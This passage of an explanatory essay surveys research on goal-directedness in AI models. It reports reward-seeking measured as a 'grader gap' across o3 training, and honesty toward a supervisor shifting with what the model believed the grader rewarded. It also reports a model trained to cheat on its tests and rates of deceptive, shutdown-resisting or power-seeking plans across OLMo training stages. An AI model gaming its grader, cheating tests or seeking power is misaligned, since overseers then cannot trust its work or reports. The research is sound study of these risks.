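Models often treat such text as suspect, so Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in code, while the developers prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the compact style more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the developers'. The researchers call the difference, in percentage points, the *grader gap*. The table gives the share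 of answers in the compact style for three imaginary models.

| Model | Grader wants compact, developers want ordinary | Grader wants ordinary, developers want compact | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 20% | +70 |
| Follows the developers | 25% | 85% | −60 |
| Ignores both | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When the researchers set other authorities against each other, such as users against developers, the gaps stayed small. Training apparently made the model more sensitive to its grader in particular.

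The model's beliefs about what the grader preferred also affected its honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then could not finish the job without it. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the job, while the early version's behaviour depended on this much less.

To check their method, the researchers tested it on models whose tendencies they already knew. One, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tests, had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The method seems to detect reward-seeking, but even an ordinary model can have a sizeable gap, so the trend over training is more informative than any single figure.

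Reward-seeking is the closest thing to a goal of the model's own in these studies, because nobody asked the model to please its grader and it did so against the wishes of users and developers. But the test doesn't distinguish whether the model values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other aim. Writing a loop one way or the other takes no extra effort, so the coding results show whose preference the model follows but not how hard it would work for approval. Researchers could measure this with psychology's progressive ratio task, which raises the work required for each reward until the subject stops.

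The trend may not be general. In December 2026, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* described an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Differences in the model and training run could explain this, but reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always increase reward-seeking by a detectable amount.

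### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The selection argument predicts that varied training favours general motives over narrow habits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) states this argument mathematically. Its framework breaks down the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

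More varied training could favor the strategy of working out what the grader wants over habits that work on only one kind of task. Suppose a developer has room for 1,000 training exercises, split equally among the kinds of task. With 10 kinds, a habit that works on only one of them gets 100 chances to improve, but with 100 kinds it gets only 10. Working out what the grader wants can be useful in all 1,000 exercises either way.

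This depends on whether what the model learns in one task carries over to others. *Physics of RL*, a post that builds a toy model of the process, states that assumption explicitly. In the toy model, training can produce perfect performance with or without reward-seeking, and the outcome depends partly on which way of thinking improves faster. A comment on the post suggests that thinking about reward might help a model discover effective strategies sooner.

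Like reward-seeking, trying to work out what the user wants is useful on almost every task, and it should benefit from variety in the same way. Reward-seeking has an advantage mainly where the grader makes mistakes, because a model that aims for the grader's approval can exploit them in ways that a model trying to help the user can't. Better graders might therefore reduce reward-seeking without making the model any less goal-directed.

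A trait can even spread without contributing to success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows that reinforcement learning can amplify traits that the reward doesn't target, because they tend to appear in the same answers as traits that the reward does target. Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader, and these are right 60% of the time because they contain more careful working. The other half are right 50% of the time. If training makes each type of answer more common in proportion to its success, the share that mention the grader rises from 50% to 0.30/0.55, or about 55%. An increase in mentions of the grader therefore doesn't prove that the model has acquired a new aim.

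### Power-seeking answers during training

If instrumental convergence applies to language models, they should show more self-preservation, resource-seeking and avoidance of oversight as they become more capable and goal-directed. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for this pattern in 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive stages of training. They gave each version the same 76 scenarios. In one, an AI organises a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and the prompt asks for its plans, including any steps that people might not notice. Another AI model judged whether each answer showed signs of deception, resistance to shutdown or similar behaviour.

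| Stage of training | Answers showing such behaviour |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which of two answers is better | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The rate rose early in reinforcement learning, then fell to less than half its starting level. Between the first and last stages in the table, the model stopped giving such answers in 13 scenarios and began giving them in 3. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell from 35.5% to 22.4% over reinforcement learning as a whole.

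Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the training rewarded correct answers to maths and programming problems, which did little to encourage the model to seek resources or avoid shutdown. The model may have become better at solving problems while its range of likely responses narrowed. If so, a model can become more capable without becoming more power-seeking.

The measurements are rough, though. A second AI judge agreed with the first only 69% of the time on average, and only 55% of the time at the peak. The researchers also cut off each answer after 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If later versions used more of that space for preliminary reasoning, a troubling plan may have been less likely to appear before the cutoff.

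The study looked at how a model proposes to reach goals it has been assigned. The scenarios sometimes invited secrecy, and the model only had to describe what it would do. A fall in the rate could therefore mean that the model had become less inclined to seek power, or just less inclined to write about it. It may have learned which answers evaluators dislike, but vigji looked for reward-seeking in Olmo 3 and didn't find it, which is evidence against that.

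### Scientist AI

Some researchers hope to build highly capable systems that don't pursue goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that fit the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer.

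Suppose someone asks the system whether a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The system assigns a 70% probability to one theory, which gives the drug a 90% chance of working, and 30% to another, which gives it a 20% chance. It therefore calculates a 69% chance that the drug will work (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2), whether or not anyone hopes it will. Bengio and colleagues suggest that such a system could also act as a safeguard by estimating the chance that another AI's planned action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

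An obvious objection is that science also requires someone to choose what to investigate, but part of that choice can be a calculation. Suppose a machine has broken down and there are eight equally likely causes. One test splits the causes into two groups of four, so it always leaves four possibilities. Another checks a single cause, which leaves seven possibilities seven times out of eight and one otherwise, for an average of 6.25. A system could recommend the first test without wanting anything.

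People can't tell from the calculation alone whether the machine is worth repairing or the money would be better spent on something else. They could keep making those decisions and ask the system only for predictions. The system would then depend on their drive, as some brain-injured patients depend on relatives to tell them when to start. Research might also go more slowly.

If the system instead chose its own experiments, noticed when they failed and tried others until it had an answer, it would be goal-directed in Soares's sense, with knowledge as its target. It might also find that more computing power or better instruments would help. The proposal is therefore more convincing for a system that answers people's questions than for one that does research by itself. The 2025 paper also describes only a design. Showing that a system can be highly capable without being goal-directed would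 require building one and testing it for both.

### Contemplative AI

Ruben Laukkonen, who studies cessation, also works on using ideas from meditation to make AI safe. *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) proposes building four principles into AI systems. *Mindfulness* would help a system notice new goals forming within it. *Emptiness* means treating goals and beliefs as approximations that depend on context, so that the system doesn't hold any of them rigidly. *Non-duality* would weaken the boundary the system draws between itself and others, and *boundless care* would give it concern for the suffering of all beings.

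This would change an AI's goals more than reduce them. Emptiness might make a system readier to drop a goal that was causing harm, but boundless care would give it a very large goal. For future systems, Laukkonen and colleagues favour an approach called active inference, partly because it would give an AI more control over its own actions. Their ideal is closer to the Buddha, who taught for 45 years out of compassion, than to a system that only answers questions.

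They tested the idea by asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to reflect on the principles before it answered prompts from AILuminate, a test of how safely models respond to hazardous requests. The model's answers improved, especially when the instructions combined the principles. A later version of the paper, *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, reports an improvement of d = 0.96. It also reports that contemplative instructions increased cooperation, with an effect above d = 7, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate.

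The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by how much the results vary, and one model given the same instructions repeatedly may hardly vary. If cooperation rose from 20% to 90% and runs typically differed from their average by 10 percentage points, d would be 7. An effect of 7 would be extraordinary in a psychology experiment, but this figure can't be compared with effects on groups of people. It shows that the instructions changed the model's behaviour consistently.

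The instructions also told the model, in effect, to consider other people's welfare, and it did. A plain request to be careful and cooperative might work as well. Safer answers and more cooperation are useful, but they don't show that the model became less attached to its goals, because a model can refuse a dangerous request and still pursue its next assignment as single-mindedly as before. They also don't show that the model kept its general cognition while becoming less attached.

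The block tasks could test this more directly. Researchers could run them with contemplative instructions, with plain safety instructions of the same length, and with neither, and measure the model's abilities each time. They could also change the goal halfway through, from building the tallest tower to building two equal ones, and see how readily the model switched. If emptiness works as Laukkonen and colleagues hope, the model with contemplative instructions should measure the blocks just as carefully but give up the old goal more easily.
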